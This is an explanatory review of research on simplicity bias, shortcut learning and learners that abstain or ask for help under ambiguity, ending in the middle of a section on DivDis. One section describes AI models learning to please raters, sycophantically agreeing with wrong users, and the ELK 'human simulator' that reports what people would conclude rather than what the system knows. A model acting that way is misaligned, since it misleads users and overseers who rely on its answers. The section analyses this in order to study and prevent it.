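*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known test of what happens when a simple rule and a complicated one both fit the labels. Each picture in its MNIST-CIFAR collection has an easy image on top, a handwritten digit on a plain background from MNIST, and a photograph from CIFAR-10 below. Every picture in one class has a zero above a car, and every picture in the other has a one above a truck. Either the digit or the vehicle is therefore enough to predict all 50,000 training labels, and the same is true of the 10,000 test pictures.

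Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy on the test. To find out which half of the image they were using, the researchers randomized one half at a time, so that it no longer matched the label, and left the other intact. When the digits on top were random, the networks did no better than chance at telling cars from trucks. When the vehicles at the bottom were random, the networks' scores for the two classes barely changed. The networks had ignored the vehicles, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it trained on the vehicles alone.

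The digits did give the networks a slightly better score than the vehicles could have, so the comparison was not quite even. Shah and colleagues also made artificial data in which every feature predicts the label perfectly. One feature is simple, because a single cut separates the positive examples from the negative ones. In each of the others, positive and negative examples alternate in five bands, so separating them takes four cuts. The networks used only the simple feature, even when there were 249 banded ones. When the researchers removed the simple feature, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the banded ones and reached 100% accuracy. The researchers also proved that a small network trained on a similar data set relies almost entirely on the simple feature, while its parameters for the banded one stay close to their random starting values.

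The researchers then made the simple feature less predictive than the others. It was uninformative for 10% of examples, so a rule that used it alone could get at most 95% right, while a rule that used a seven-band feature could still get 100%. Six networks of different sizes scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new examples, and fell to chance when the researchers scrambled the simple feature. They scored between 98.4% and 99.9% on the training examples, so they had apparently memorised most of the exceptions instead of learning a seven-band feature that would have predicted them. When trained without the simple feature, the same networks scored 100% on new examples.

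Combining several independently trained networks did not help much, because they all relied on the same simple feature. Comparing repeated training runs, as D'Amour and colleagues did, would not reveal this kind of ambiguity for the same reason.

*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) repeated the experiment with all ten digits and ten kinds of photograph, and the networks again relied mainly on the digits. Researchers, including Yunis (2026) in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, have since found ways to make networks use the photographs too. These deliberately lopsided tests all show that the bias can be total, whereas the X-ray networks in the hospital audits seem to have relied partly on the intended signs and partly on other clues. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden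 Layer Neural Networks* that researchers used such artificial pictures because there was no general definition of a "feature", and it is easier to say what the features are when someone has joined them together. They supplied a rigorous definition, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

### Easy to extract or good at predicting

Shah and colleagues measured simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary between two classes. Other researchers use frequency, the number of parameters a network needs, how easily a linear classifier can read a feature out of an untrained network, or the length of the shortest program. Paren lists these definitions and expects them to mostly agree except in specially constructed cases, but all of them are hard to apply to a photograph of a husky in the snow.

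In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separated two properties of a feature: its predictivity, or how often it agrees with the label, and its availability, or how easily a network can extract it from the input. They generated data with two features, one of which agreed with the label 90% of the time, and made the other more available by scaling up the numbers that encoded it. They then compared each trained network with the statistically best classifier, which relies on each feature only as much as its predictivity warrants.

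When both features were 90% predictive, networks relied too much on the more available one. With enough scaling, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive. At 64 times the strength, a feature that was right 85% of the time could outweigh one that was right 90% of the time. Linear models showed little of this bias. A single layer of the non-linear units that most networks use was enough to introduce it, and more layers made it stronger.

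The researchers then made pictures of a circle and a square, using the colour of each shape to represent one of the two features. A standard image network relied too much on the circle when it was larger than the square, even if its colour was the less reliable guide. Size alone might therefore partly explain why networks rely on backgrounds, such as the forest around a tank or the snow around a wolf, which fill more of the photograph than the object does.

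A feature's availability can't explain why networks use it if researchers inferred the availability from that use. Hermann and colleagues avoid this circularity by setting availability in advance, which is possible only in data they generate themselves. In existing datasets, researchers have to measure availability, and *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's measured availability rises with its correlation with the label. In real data, it is therefore hard to tell whether a network uses a feature because it is highly available or because it predicts the label well.

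The strength of the bias also depends on the learner. Paren compared plain networks with transformers, the design behind most language models. The transformers learned the odd-or-even rule from noisy labels in cases where plain networks memorised the noise, but they had more trouble when the rule involved many bits. The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings, so the design may not be the only cause. Teney and colleagues, whom Paren cites, changed the non-linear units to build networks that favour complex functions. Simplicity bias is thus a property of the networks people usually choose. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) reports that, for image models, different tasks benefit from different amounts of it.

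### Changing the mix of training data

Real collections often contain a few discriminating examples, and the explicit prior can be extended to predict how many it takes to change the learner's choice of rule. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) scores each rule by adding the number of bits needed to describe it to the number needed to record the labels using it. A label with probability p under the rule takes −log₂ p bits to record. The learner picks the rule with the lowest total.

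Suppose that 5% of the tank photographs break the link between tanks and sunshine. Correcting the brightness rule's errors then takes about 0.29 bits per photograph, whereas the tank rule gets every label right and needs no corrections. The brightness rule's description is 20 bits shorter, but the corrections use up that saving after about 70 photographs. If only one photograph in a thousand breaks the link, it takes about 1,750. If none does, the brightness rule remains shorter however many photographs there are.

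Marty and colleagues tested this by training networks to sort coloured pictures of handwritten digits by whether the digit was less than or greater than 5. In one set of experiments, colour also predicted the label, but less reliably than shape did. Networks used colour when they had few examples and shape when they had many. In another set, each picture had a small watermark that predicted the label better than shape did, but only for a network that had memorised a long list of patterns. Networks used shape at moderate amounts of data and the watermarks when they had more. Across all the experiments, the amount of data at which networks changed from one feature to the other correlated with the predicted amount at 0.976. The networks changed gradually, though, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch.

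The researchers measured the length of a rule by training networks on data in which only the relevant feature predicted the label, then adding up the extra error the networks made before they learned the rule. A short rule is therefore one that this kind of network learns from few examples. The prediction about networks succeeded, but the lengths don't apply to a different kind of learner.

The watermark experiments also show that more data can make a learner miss the intended category. If the unintended feature is complicated but predicts the training labels better than the intended one, the learner is less likely to pick it up from a small training set.

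Developers can also change the mix of training examples without collecting new ones. In *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization in LLMs*, Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026) briefly trained a very small language model on 262,000 maths problems with solutions and noted which ones it learned slowly, about 38% of the collection. They then repeated these problems in the training data of four larger models, whose accuracy on maths tests rose by up to 18% relative to ordinary training. Repeating the same number of randomly chosen problems made little difference, and repeating the easy ones made the models worse, so the extra training steps were not the cause. The researchers attribute the gain to a weaker simplicity bias, because less of the training goes to features the models would have learned quickly anyway.

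This was a test of mathematical skill, and the problems did not have ambiguous labels. The method might work well for a collection with a few cloudy tanks, since the slow examples would tend to be the photographs that the brightness rule gets wrong. Repeating those photographs could help because ordinary training treats each copy as another error to correct, even though a second copy adds no new information. If the collection has no cloudy tanks, it has no useful examples to repeat.

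### Is the simplest rule the intended one?

The tank example assumed that "contains a tank" takes 20 bits more to describe than "bright picture", which is plausible for a learner that starts from raw pixels. A system that has already learned to recognise vehicles from millions of other pictures might need only 12 bits to specify tanks, two more than brightness, because it can reuse that concept. The odds in favour of brightness would then fall from a million to one to 4 to 1, and a single photograph of a tank on a cloudy day would reverse them, even with 1% label noise. If specifying tanks took fewer than 10 bits, the system would choose the intended category from the sunny photographs alone.

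This is the main argument for expecting pretrained models (models already trained on large, general datasets) to generalise as their designers intend. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes the reliable rule easier to learn in this way, although they trained all the networks in their experiments from scratch. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar hope for language models that learn from human ratings. The ratings contain mistakes, but they may match what people want closely enough that the intended behaviour is the simplest explanation for them. A model that learned this behaviour would treat the mistakes as noise.

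Burns and colleagues (2023) trained strong language models on labels produced by weaker ones. The strong models corrected some of the weak models' errors, although they were never shown the right answers. They corrected more when they were first trained on extra unlabelled material related to the task, as one would expect if familiarity with a concept makes it easier to pick out.

The other side of the dispute worries that a proxy is even simpler than the intended rule or fits the data better. The rules "give good answers" and "give answers the rater approves of" agree wherever raters judge correctly. Suppose, for illustration, that the rule about good answers takes 20 bits to describe and the rule about approval takes 30, because it includes the raters' habits as well, so the intended rule starts with an advantage. Suppose also that 5% of ratings are wrong. The table gives the total number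 of bits for each rule after 100 ratings, calculated as for the tank photographs.

| Rule | Description | Total if the mistakes are random | Total if the mistakes are predictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give good answers | 20 bits | 49 bits | 49 bits |
| Give answers the rater approves of | 30 bits | 59 bits | 30 bits |

Random mistakes count equally against both rules, so the intended rule stays ahead however many ratings people provide. Predictable mistakes count only against the intended rule, which falls behind after about 35 ratings. The watermarks overtook the digits for the same reason. So a learner can pick the wrong category even when the intended one is simpler, if people make consistent mistakes and the learner sees enough of them.

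Harris and colleagues accept both halves of this argument. Their example of a predictable mistake is raters approving of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong. The rule "agree with the user" is short and explains many ratings. A proxy like this may need no detailed knowledge of the rater, in which case it could be simpler than the intended rule from the start.

If people rate only the cases they can judge correctly, the intended rule and the proxy fit the ratings equally well, and only simplicity decides between them. Christiano and colleagues (2021) described such a case in their work on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a system to report what it knows. A system that answers questions could be a "direct translator", which reports what the system represents about the situation, or a "human simulator", which reports what a person would conclude from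 the evidence available to them. The two give the same answers whenever that evidence is sufficient. A direct translator has to turn the system's internal representations into human terms. A human simulator needs a model of how people reason, but a system trained on human writing may already have a good one. Pretraining can therefore make both the proxy and the intended rule easier to learn, and the argument from familiar concepts doesn't show which one it helps more.

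The two sides make different predictions about what happens as models and data grow. If pretraining makes the intended category the simplest, more capable models should need fewer examples that distinguish it from the proxy, and they should give good answers even where raters reliably prefer bad ones. More ratings of the same kind should do no harm. If the proxy is still simpler, more capable models should become better at predicting what raters will approve of, including their mistakes, and more ratings would make the problem worse.

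The results of Burns and colleagues fit neither prediction completely, because the strong models copied some of their teachers' errors and corrected others. This is roughly what the calculation predicts if some errors were easier to predict than others. Sycophancy has also persisted in language models that plainly have the concept of a correct answer, so having the concept isn't enough when the feedback consistently rewards something else. Harris and colleagues therefore try to change how the model interprets the feedback by describing the evaluator's weaknesses in the training prompts.

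## Formal methods for noticing ambiguity and asking about it

A learner with a strong simplicity bias adopts one of the rules that fit the training data and gives no sign that others also fit. It could instead keep several rules, compare their answers on each new input, and ask a person for the label when the answers differ. Theorists have proved how many questions such a learner needs and under which assumptions it avoids mistakes. These guarantees depend heavily on which rules the learner can consider.

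### Answering only when the rules agree

The best-known version is KWIK learning, which Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) developed in *Knows What It Knows* from work on programs that learn by exploring. In one of their examples, a program has to find the cheapest of three routes, where the cost of each stretch of road depends on three features with unknown weights. The program first takes a route that costs 13. If it then assumes that all three weights are equal, which fits every cost observed so far, it predicts that the other two routes cost 14 and never tries them, even though one of them costs 12. A program that checked which costs its data determines would find a stretch of that cheaper route whose cost it could not work out, and would have a reason to try it.

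A KWIK learner starts with a set H of rules, one of which is true. Inputs can arrive in any order, including one that an adversary has chosen to mislead the learner. For each input, the learner either predicts the output or answers "don't know" (written ⊥). Each prediction must be within ε of the correct output, and the whole run fails if any prediction falls outside that margin. After a "don't know", the learner sees the output. The chance of a failed run must be at most δ, and the number of "don't know" answers must stay within a fixed limit.

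If the set of rules H is finite and the labels contain no noise, the learner can check every rule. It predicts when all the remaining rules give the same output and asks when they differ. Each answer contradicts at least one remaining rule, and the learner discards every rule the answer contradicts. It never discards the true rule, so it makes no mistakes and asks at most |H| − 1 questions, where |H| is the number of rules. The numbers ε and δ matter when outputs are noisy. To estimate how often a bent coin lands heads, a KWIK learner needs about ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) tosses, which is 185 for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

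Suppose the learner starts with the four rules that fit the strawberry, the apple, the cherry and the carrot, and the designers mean "red and fruit".

| New input | Do the remaining rules agree? | What the learner does | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberry | Yes, on "yes" | Predicts "yes" | Red; fruit; red and fruit; red or fruit |
| Banana | No | Asks, and hears "no" | Red; red and fruit |
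| Lemon | Yes, on "no" | Predicts "no" | Red; red and fruit |
| Fire engine | No | Asks, and hears "no" | Red and fruit |

The learner asks two questions, one below the limit of three. With other sets of rules, a learner can reach the limit. For example, if exactly one of 100 mushrooms is poisonous, a learner that sees the poisonous one last has to ask about the other 99.

Allowing a learner a few mistakes can greatly reduce the number of questions it needs to ask. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2016) cites an earlier result that a learner allowed k mistakes needs to answer "don't know" at most (k + 1)|H|^(1/(k + 1)) times, where |H| is the number of candidate rules. With a million rules, the limit falls from 999,999 when no mistakes are allowed to 2,000 for one mistake, 300 for two and 60 for five.

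The learner can keep to 2,000 questions by predicting with the majority of the remaining rules whenever at most 1,000 rules disagree with that majority. If the prediction is wrong, at most 1,000 rules remain, and the learner needs at most 999 more questions. If there are more than 1,000 rules on each side, the learner asks, and the answer eliminates more than 1,000 of them, so the learner asks such questions fewer than 1,000 times. This method is unsuitable if the one mistake could be fatal.

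Some simple kinds of rule take a very large number of questions to learn without mistakes. Li and colleagues give the example of rules that require every feature on some unknown list. With n features, a learner that guesses "no" when unsure makes at most n + 1 mistakes, but a KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(n/2) questions. For 40 features, that is at most 41 mistakes, compared with about a million questions.

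### When the true rule is outside the set

KWIK learning's guarantee holds only if the true rule is in H, an assumption called realizability. Suppose the designers want red fruit that is safe to eat, but the learner describes objects only by whether they are red and whether they are fruit. When it meets a poisonous holly berry, all four rules give "yes", so it predicts "yes" without asking. Asking about bananas and fire engines would not have prevented this error, because the answers only help the learner choose among the same four rules.

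Li and colleagues' algorithm can in principle detect that H lacks the true rule by eliminating every rule in H, but this never happens with yes-or-no labels. The learner sees a label only after asking, and it asks only when some remaining rules give "yes" and others "no", so either label leaves at least one rule. The label "no" for the holly berry would eliminate all four rules, but the learner never asks for it. Li and colleagues also require the limit on questions to hold when H lacks the true rule, although the predictions may then be wrong. They left open how to adapt KWIK to this case.

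*Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (Szita and Szepesvári, 2011) replaced realizability with a weaker assumption. The learner must know a number Δ such that some rule in H is within Δ of the truth, as *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (2021) explains. Szita and Szepesvári found that learning could be substantially slower, even in simple problems. Taylor and colleagues note that for linear rules, such as the one for road costs, the number of labels may grow exponentially with the number of features. If the linear rule is exact and there is no noise, the number of questions is at most the number of features.

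Linear learners need few questions because they can combine earlier answers. Suppose a stretch of road with all three features costs 3 and one with only the first feature costs 1. A stretch with only the other two must cost 3 − 1 = 2. But if every real cost can differ from the linear rule by up to Δ, this result can be wrong by as much as 3Δ, and combining more answers can add further error.

Zhang and Chaudhuri studied yes-or-no labels that follow a rule in H except on at most l inputs. The holly berry is one such exception. They showed that, for some finite sets H, any learner that abstains only a finite number of times must make at least l mistakes in the worst case.

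### Active learning, conformal prediction and a grain of truth

Three other approaches make different assumptions about the rules and inputs.

| Method | Assumption | Guarantee | If the inputs change after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| KWIK learning | The true rule is in H | Accurate predictions and a limited number of questions | Still holds |
| Active learning | Usually a simple set of rules, with inputs from one source | Low error on that source with few labels | Lapses |
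| Conformal prediction | Every order of the examples is equally likely | A set of labels that includes the right one, say, 95% of the time | Lapses |
| Bayesian learning with a grain of truth | The learner's prior gives the true rule enough weight | Nearly as good as having the right prior, in some cases | Can still hold |

In active learning, the learner chooses which inputs people label. Suppose strawberries count as "ripe" above some unknown point on a colour scale from 0 to 1. The learner can find that point to within a thousandth in ten questions by always asking about the middle of the range still in doubt. A learner that gets labels for random strawberries needs about a thousand labels. More generally, *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (2023) gives the number of labels as proportional to log(1/ε) for the active learner and 1/ε for the passive one, where ε is the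 target error.

After the ten questions, the learner still doesn't know the answer within a gap of a thousandth. Few ordinary strawberries fall in the gap, but someone who wanted to fool the learner could choose every strawberry from it. Taylor and colleagues imagine an army that disguises its tanks once it learns that a classifier is looking for them. Most guarantees for active learning don't cover this case, because they assume that the inputs in use come from a source the learner could sample during training.

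A conformal predictor gives each input a set of labels instead of a single one. For each possible label, it measures how unusual the new example would be among the earlier ones if it had that label, and it drops the labels that would put the example among the most unusual 5%. An ambiguous input will often get several labels. The set is guaranteed to contain the correct label 95% of the time, but this is an average over all inputs. If 3% of the inputs are bananas, the predictor could give every banana a single wrong label and still be right 97% of the time. If people later use it only on bananas, it could be wrong every time. Taylor and colleagues consider such a guarantee too weak for systems in which a single error could do great harm.

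The fourth method starts from a prior Q, which gives each rule a weight before any labels arrive. In her 2016 talk for MIRI, Taylor supposed that Q is wrong and that a better prior P, unknown to the learner, gives the real probability of each rule. She proposed the condition Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k for every rule f, which means that the learner underestimates no rule's probability by more than a factor of k. Adding up the condition over all the rules under which an action would be disastrous shows that the learner underestimates the risk of disaster by at most the same factor. If k is 1,000, a learner that must keep the real risk below one in a thousand can act without asking only when its own estimate is below one in a million.

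In the tank example, where the prior favours brightness by about a million to one, an ordinary Bayesian learner would almost ignore the tank rule. If k is a million, the learner has to account for the rule, because P could give it most of the weight. But up to about a million rules can each have a weight of one in a million, so the learner may have to ask about many of them.

Taylor reported initial results suggesting that, at least in some cases, a learner could do fairly well under this condition while avoiding catastrophic behaviour. The condition restricts rules, not inputs, so it still holds when the inputs change. It fails if Q gives the true rule no weight. For example, a prior that covers only rules about redness and fruit gives no weight to "edible red fruit".

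### Shades of brightness and weeks of wind

Yudkowsky described on his Arbital page how a learner might ask many questions and still miss the ambiguity. Brightness is the simplest difference between the tank photographs and the others, so the learner finds it first. To find out how bright a picture has to be, the learner shows the user random patterns of pixels at intermediate brightness. The user sees no tanks in them and labels them all "not tank". The learner concludes that only very sunny pictures count as tanks.

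The user's answers are correct, but they only make the learner more precise about the wrong category. A random pattern at full brightness would have revealed the mistake, because the user would have marked it "not tank" as well. The learner doesn't show the user one because it already classifies bright pictures as positive. Yudkowsky therefore distinguished finding the exact boundary of a category from noticing that more than one plausible category fits the examples.

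Soares worried about the opposite failure, in which the learner asks about wind and elevation for weeks before it asks whether brains matter. This can happen if the learner considers too many rules. Suppose it describes objects by ten yes-or-no features and allows every possible rule. A label for one kind of object then gives it no information about any other kind. If the examples cover two of the 1,024 kinds, the learner has to ask about each of the other 1,022.

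Yudkowsky's learner considers too few rules and Soares's considers too many, and the KWIK limit doesn't help designers find the right number. The limit is on the total number of questions, so a question about wind counts as much as one about brains, and asking the important one first makes no difference. Soares thought a system with a good model of people might already have the information to put these questions in order, but that it would be difficult to design the system to use that information in the right way.

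Taylor, writing as jessicat (2016) in *Reliable prediction*, warned that active learners may ask "weird" questions instead of informative ones. One remedy she mentioned is to choose questions only from a realistic model of the questions people might ask. This would exclude the random pixels. But a model based on past experience might also exclude mechanical figures that imitate happiness, which are the cases Soares wanted the system to ask about.

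### Narrower boundaries and second concepts

Yudkowsky suggested several ways to look for a category that the learner has missed. One is to draw a narrower boundary around the positive examples, even if that boundary is more complicated. Taylor and colleagues developed this idea under the name "conservative concepts". They imagined a system that has seen 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects and now has to make a screwdriver. The simplest rule that separates the two groups may also accept extremely tiny screwdrivers, which could be cheaper to make. The narrowest rule accepts only the 10,000 screwdrivers in the training set. The system can't copy any of those exactly, so it couldn't make one that the rule accepts.

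They wanted a boundary in between, and suggested accepting only objects that are unambiguously positive. Under the four fruit rules, these are the red fruits. A system collecting objects in the category would pick strawberries and leave bananas and fire engines alone until someone labels them. It would miss some things the designers wanted, but this is usually a less serious mistake than taking something harmful. The method doesn't help with the holly berry, which is also unambiguously positive if every rule ignores edibility.

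Yudkowsky also suggests that the system generate random examples of the concept it has learned and check whether it can distinguish them from the real positive examples, which could reveal a feature that its rule leaves out. If the concept is "bright picture", most of the generated pictures will have no tank, whereas all the real ones have one, and this difference would be a reason to ask about tanks. But Taylor and colleagues point out that a system may be much better at detecting differences than at producing accurate copies. It might always be able to distinguish its own screwdrivers from real ones by the exact shade of the paint, for example, so it would need some way to tell which differences matter.

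The system can also suppress the concept it has learned and train again. For example, engineers could adjust all the tank photographs to the same brightness. If a new classifier can still separate the two groups, at least one other rule fits the labels, and the engineers can look for pictures that the two classifiers label differently. This method doesn't require a list of possible rules in advance. Researchers have since trained image classifiers to disagree in a similar way. But the second rule may be as irrelevant as the first, such as a difference between two rolls of film. Suppressing a concept that nobody has identified is also harder than evening out brightness.

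### Why did the teacher choose these examples?

Yudkowsky's last suggestion, made in passing, was "Gricean implication", named after the philosopher Paul Grice, who studied how listeners work out what a speaker means from what the speaker chose to say. If all the examples are red fruit, the learner can suspect that the category is limited to fruit, because a teacher who wanted to convey "red" would probably have included a fire engine or a brick. Soares similarly recommended studying how people learn concepts from a few examples, and pointed to the work of the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum.

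Tenenbaum's size principle quantifies this suspicion. Suppose there are 1,000 red objects, 10 of them fruits, and the teacher picks three examples at random from the intended category, putting each back before picking the next. If the category is "red fruit", the chance of picking a particular three in order is (1/10)³, or one in a thousand. If it is "red", the chance is (1/1,000)³, or one in a billion. Three red fruits therefore favour the narrower category by a million to one, which is about 20 bits of evidence and about enough to offset a 20-bit advantage in simplicity for "red".

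The principle needs a prior as well, because the smallest category that fits isn't always the best guess. Tenenbaum's example is a child who sees three different horses and hears the word "horse". "All animals" fits, but three random animals would be unlikely to all be horses. "All horses except Clydesdales" is slightly smaller than "all horses", but few words have such a contrived meaning. "All horses" is the best guess because it is narrow enough to make the three examples unsurprising and is also a natural meaning for a word.

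This evidence exists only if the teacher chose examples from the category. If the designers meant "red" but took all their pictures at a greengrocer's, the learner would still count three red fruits as million-to-one evidence for "red fruit", and five as ten-billion-to-one evidence. In the tank photographs, the principle favours "tank in sunshine" because it is narrower than either "tank" or "sunny picture", although the researchers probably had no such category in mind.

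The size principle is more reliable for choosing questions. If the category were "red", three random examples would all be fruit only one time in a million, so a system has good reason to ask whether fruit matters. The same reasoning could help with Soares's problem. The happy people in the training examples would appear in all sorts of wind, so the system would have no reason to ask about wind. But they would all have brains, so the question of whether brains matter would rank near the top. Some less useful questions would also rank there, such as whether the people have to be on Earth, since all of them would be.

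### Guarantees for inputs from anywhere

In 2016 Taylor and colleagues asked for methods that don't assume realizability (that the true rule is among those the learner considers) or require all inputs to come from a single source. Theorists have since made progress on relaxing both requirements, mainly by allowing learners to abstain.

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) considers a learner that gets labelled examples from one source and an unlabelled batch of test inputs from anywhere, possibly an adversary. The learner produces a classifier and a selector that decides which inputs to leave unanswered. With an error limit of 1%, the selector may reject at most 1% of inputs from the training source, and the classifier may give wrong answers on at most 1% of the test inputs. A learner trained on strawberries and carrots could meet both conditions by leaving every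 banana unanswered.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this is possible for any set of rules with a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible the set is. Before that, no such guarantee existed even for intervals on a line. Their main result assumes realizability, and the algorithm must search for the best-fitting rule, which can take too long to be practical even for simple kinds of rule.

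*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with a cruder one that accepts or rejects the whole test batch. It proves that an efficient algorithm for either method yields one for the other if the training source can be anything. A learner that rejects a batch has detected some difference between the training and test inputs. An algorithm can repeat the test on smaller and smaller regions to find the ones that contain mostly test inputs, then reject only the inputs in those regions.

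The equivalence also means that the cruder method is no easier to compute, and both face known computational obstacles even with linear classifiers. Klivans and colleagues avoided these obstacles by letting the learner request labels for inputs of its choice before it sees the test batch. The learner uses those labels to estimate the boundary, then classifies only inputs far enough from it that the remaining error in the estimate can't change their label. Their algorithm is efficient for linear classifiers with any training source.

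Montasser (2026), in *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention*, gave the first general guarantee of this kind for inputs that arrive one at a time without assuming realizability. The labels can be anything. Some inputs come from a fixed source and an adversary inserts others, without telling the learner which are which. The learner can abstain on the adversary's inputs without penalty, but abstentions on ordinary inputs count against it. The algorithm uses pairs of rules called brackets, each made up of a strict rule and a lenient one, with other rules lying between them. If the two agree on an input, so do all the rules in between, and the pair gives that answer. If they differ, the pair abstains.

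Over T inputs, a learner can limit both its unnecessary abstentions and its mistakes beyond those of the best rule in the set to about T^(2/3) each, ignoring factors that depend on the set and the logarithm of T. For a million inputs, that is about 10,000 of each, or 1%. Even when one rule in the set is always correct, for some simple sets any learner that doesn't know the source in advance must make on the order of √T mistakes or √T unnecessary abstentions, which is about 1,000 in a million.

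Montasser's guarantee compares the learner with the best rule in its set, so it gives little protection when all the rules make the same mistake. If they all accept holly berries, the learner may accept them too. The guarantee also requires some inputs to come from a fixed source. If an adversary chooses them all, even intervals on a line become impossible to learn, because the adversary can always pick another point between the last known "yes" and the last known "no". *Learning When to Stop* (2026) concludes that any guarantee under arbitrary shift must either assume some structure or let the learner abstain in some cases. It applies this to systems that imitate an expert, which can stop and hand control back.

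### Asking a mentor when mistakes are permanent

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies learners whose mistakes can do irreparable harm. At each step, the learner either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the learner tries to maximise the product of these chances. If every action is 99.9% safe, the chance of getting through 1,000 steps is only 37%. The usual guarantees, which limit the average loss per step, are therefore too weak.

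"Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help" proves that, in general, a learner must either keep asking a mentor for help at a steady rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could avoid it with certainty. The paper then shows that the learner can do better under two assumptions. First, the mentor's behaviour must belong to a known set that is learnable in the ordinary sense. Second, the mentor's action for one input must be nearly as safe for a similar input. Copying the mentor's action for input x′ when the input is x must reduce safety by at most L‖x − x′‖, where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the inputs and L is a fixed number. Under these assumptions, the learner becomes nearly as safe as the mentor over time, and the share of steps on which it asks for help falls towards zero.

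Earlier methods of asking for help mostly used Bayesian inference, which needs a prior that includes the true model of the world or a close approximation. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended help-seeking to environments where actions permanently change what can happen later. Its learner can achieve high reward while becoming less dependent on the mentor it asks for help.

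The assumption about similar situations replaces the Bayesian prior, but whether it holds depends on how the system measures similarity. On camera, a mechanical figure that imitates happiness may look almost identical to a happy person. If the system compares camera images, it may copy what the mentor did for the person instead of asking the mentor about the figure. The assumption could then hold only with an enormous L, which would make the guarantee nearly useless.

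## Experiments with image classifiers where two rules fit perfectly

KWIK learning and similar methods compare rules from a set supplied by the designers. Ordinary training of an image network produces only one rule, so there is nothing to compare. Since 2021, researchers have trained networks to produce several rules at once, all of which fit the labels but classify other pictures differently, so that a person can choose among them. To test these methods, they delete every training example on which known rules disagree, so that at least two of those rules fit the remaining data perfectly.

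### Birds on the wrong background

The best-known test uses Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting pictures of waterbirds and landbirds onto photographs of water and land. The classifier has to identify which kind of bird each picture shows. Of the 4,795 training pictures, 4,555 show a bird on its usual background and 240 show one on the other. A rule based only on the background therefore gets about 95% of these pictures right.

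Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, deleted the 240 images in which the bird and background did not match, so "waterbird" and "water in the background" both fit every label. They then tested networks on all four combinations of bird and background.

They reported worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination a network classifies least accurately. On a test with equal numbers of all four combinations, a network that uses only the background gets every matching picture right and every other picture wrong, so its average accuracy is 50% and its worst-group accuracy is 0%. An ordinary network trained on the fully correlated version scored 60.5% on average and 7.0% in its worst group.

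Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that averaging over very different kinds of example can mislead on other benchmarks too. It can produce a pattern often seen in tests, where models that do better on an ordinary test also do better on data from elsewhere. People have taken this pattern as a sign that misleading clues rarely matter in practice.

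### Two heads with independent answers

Lee and colleagues call their method DivDis, short for "diversify and disambiguate". It starts from the ε-optimal set, which contains every rule whose average error on the source of the training data is at most ε:

F^ε = {f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ ε}

Here F is the set of rules the network can represent, and L(f) is the average error of rule f. This is the consistent set with an error tolerance of ε. In ordinary Waterbirds, the background rule has an error of about 5%, so the set for ε = 1% excludes it. In the fully correlated version, its error is zero, so the set includes it even for ε = 0.

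The set is far too large to search, so the method also uses unlabelled pictures from the setting where people will use the classifier. It treats two rules as the same if they give the same answers on all of these pictures. In the running example, the labelled pictures show cows on grass and camels on sand. A rule based on the animal and a rule based on the background both fit all the labelled pictures, but they give different answers for an unlabelled picture of a cow in the desert.

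DivDis trains one network with several "heads". The heads share every layer except the last, and each gives its own answer. Training minimises the sum of three penalties:

Σ L_fit(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σ L_reg(fᵢ)

The first penalty is for each head's errors on the labelled pictures. The second is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled pictures, which measures how much knowing one prediction helps in guessing the other. The third keeps each head's mix of predictions close to the mix the designers expect. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ weight the last two penalties.

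Suppose the unlabelled pictures contain the four combinations of bird and background in equal numbers, and the first head uses the background. The table shows four ways the second head could answer.

| Second head's answers on the unlabelled pictures | Agreement with the first head | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the background | 100% | 1 bit |
| The opposite of the background | 0% | 1 bit |
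| Follow the bird | 50% | 0 bits |
| "Waterbird" every time | 50% | 0 bits |

If training rewarded disagreement, the second head would do best by giving the opposite of the first head's answers, and it would still be using the background rather than the bird. Mutual information is just as high when the second head always contradicts the first as when it copies it, because in both cases one head's answers can be predicted from the other's. The third penalty rules out a head that always gives the same answer, which would also be independent of the first.

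In a simple test with points on a plane, both heads first learned nearly the same rule. Their rules diverged after about 100 training steps, once the heads fitted the labels and could reduce the mutual information.

### Choosing a head with a few labels

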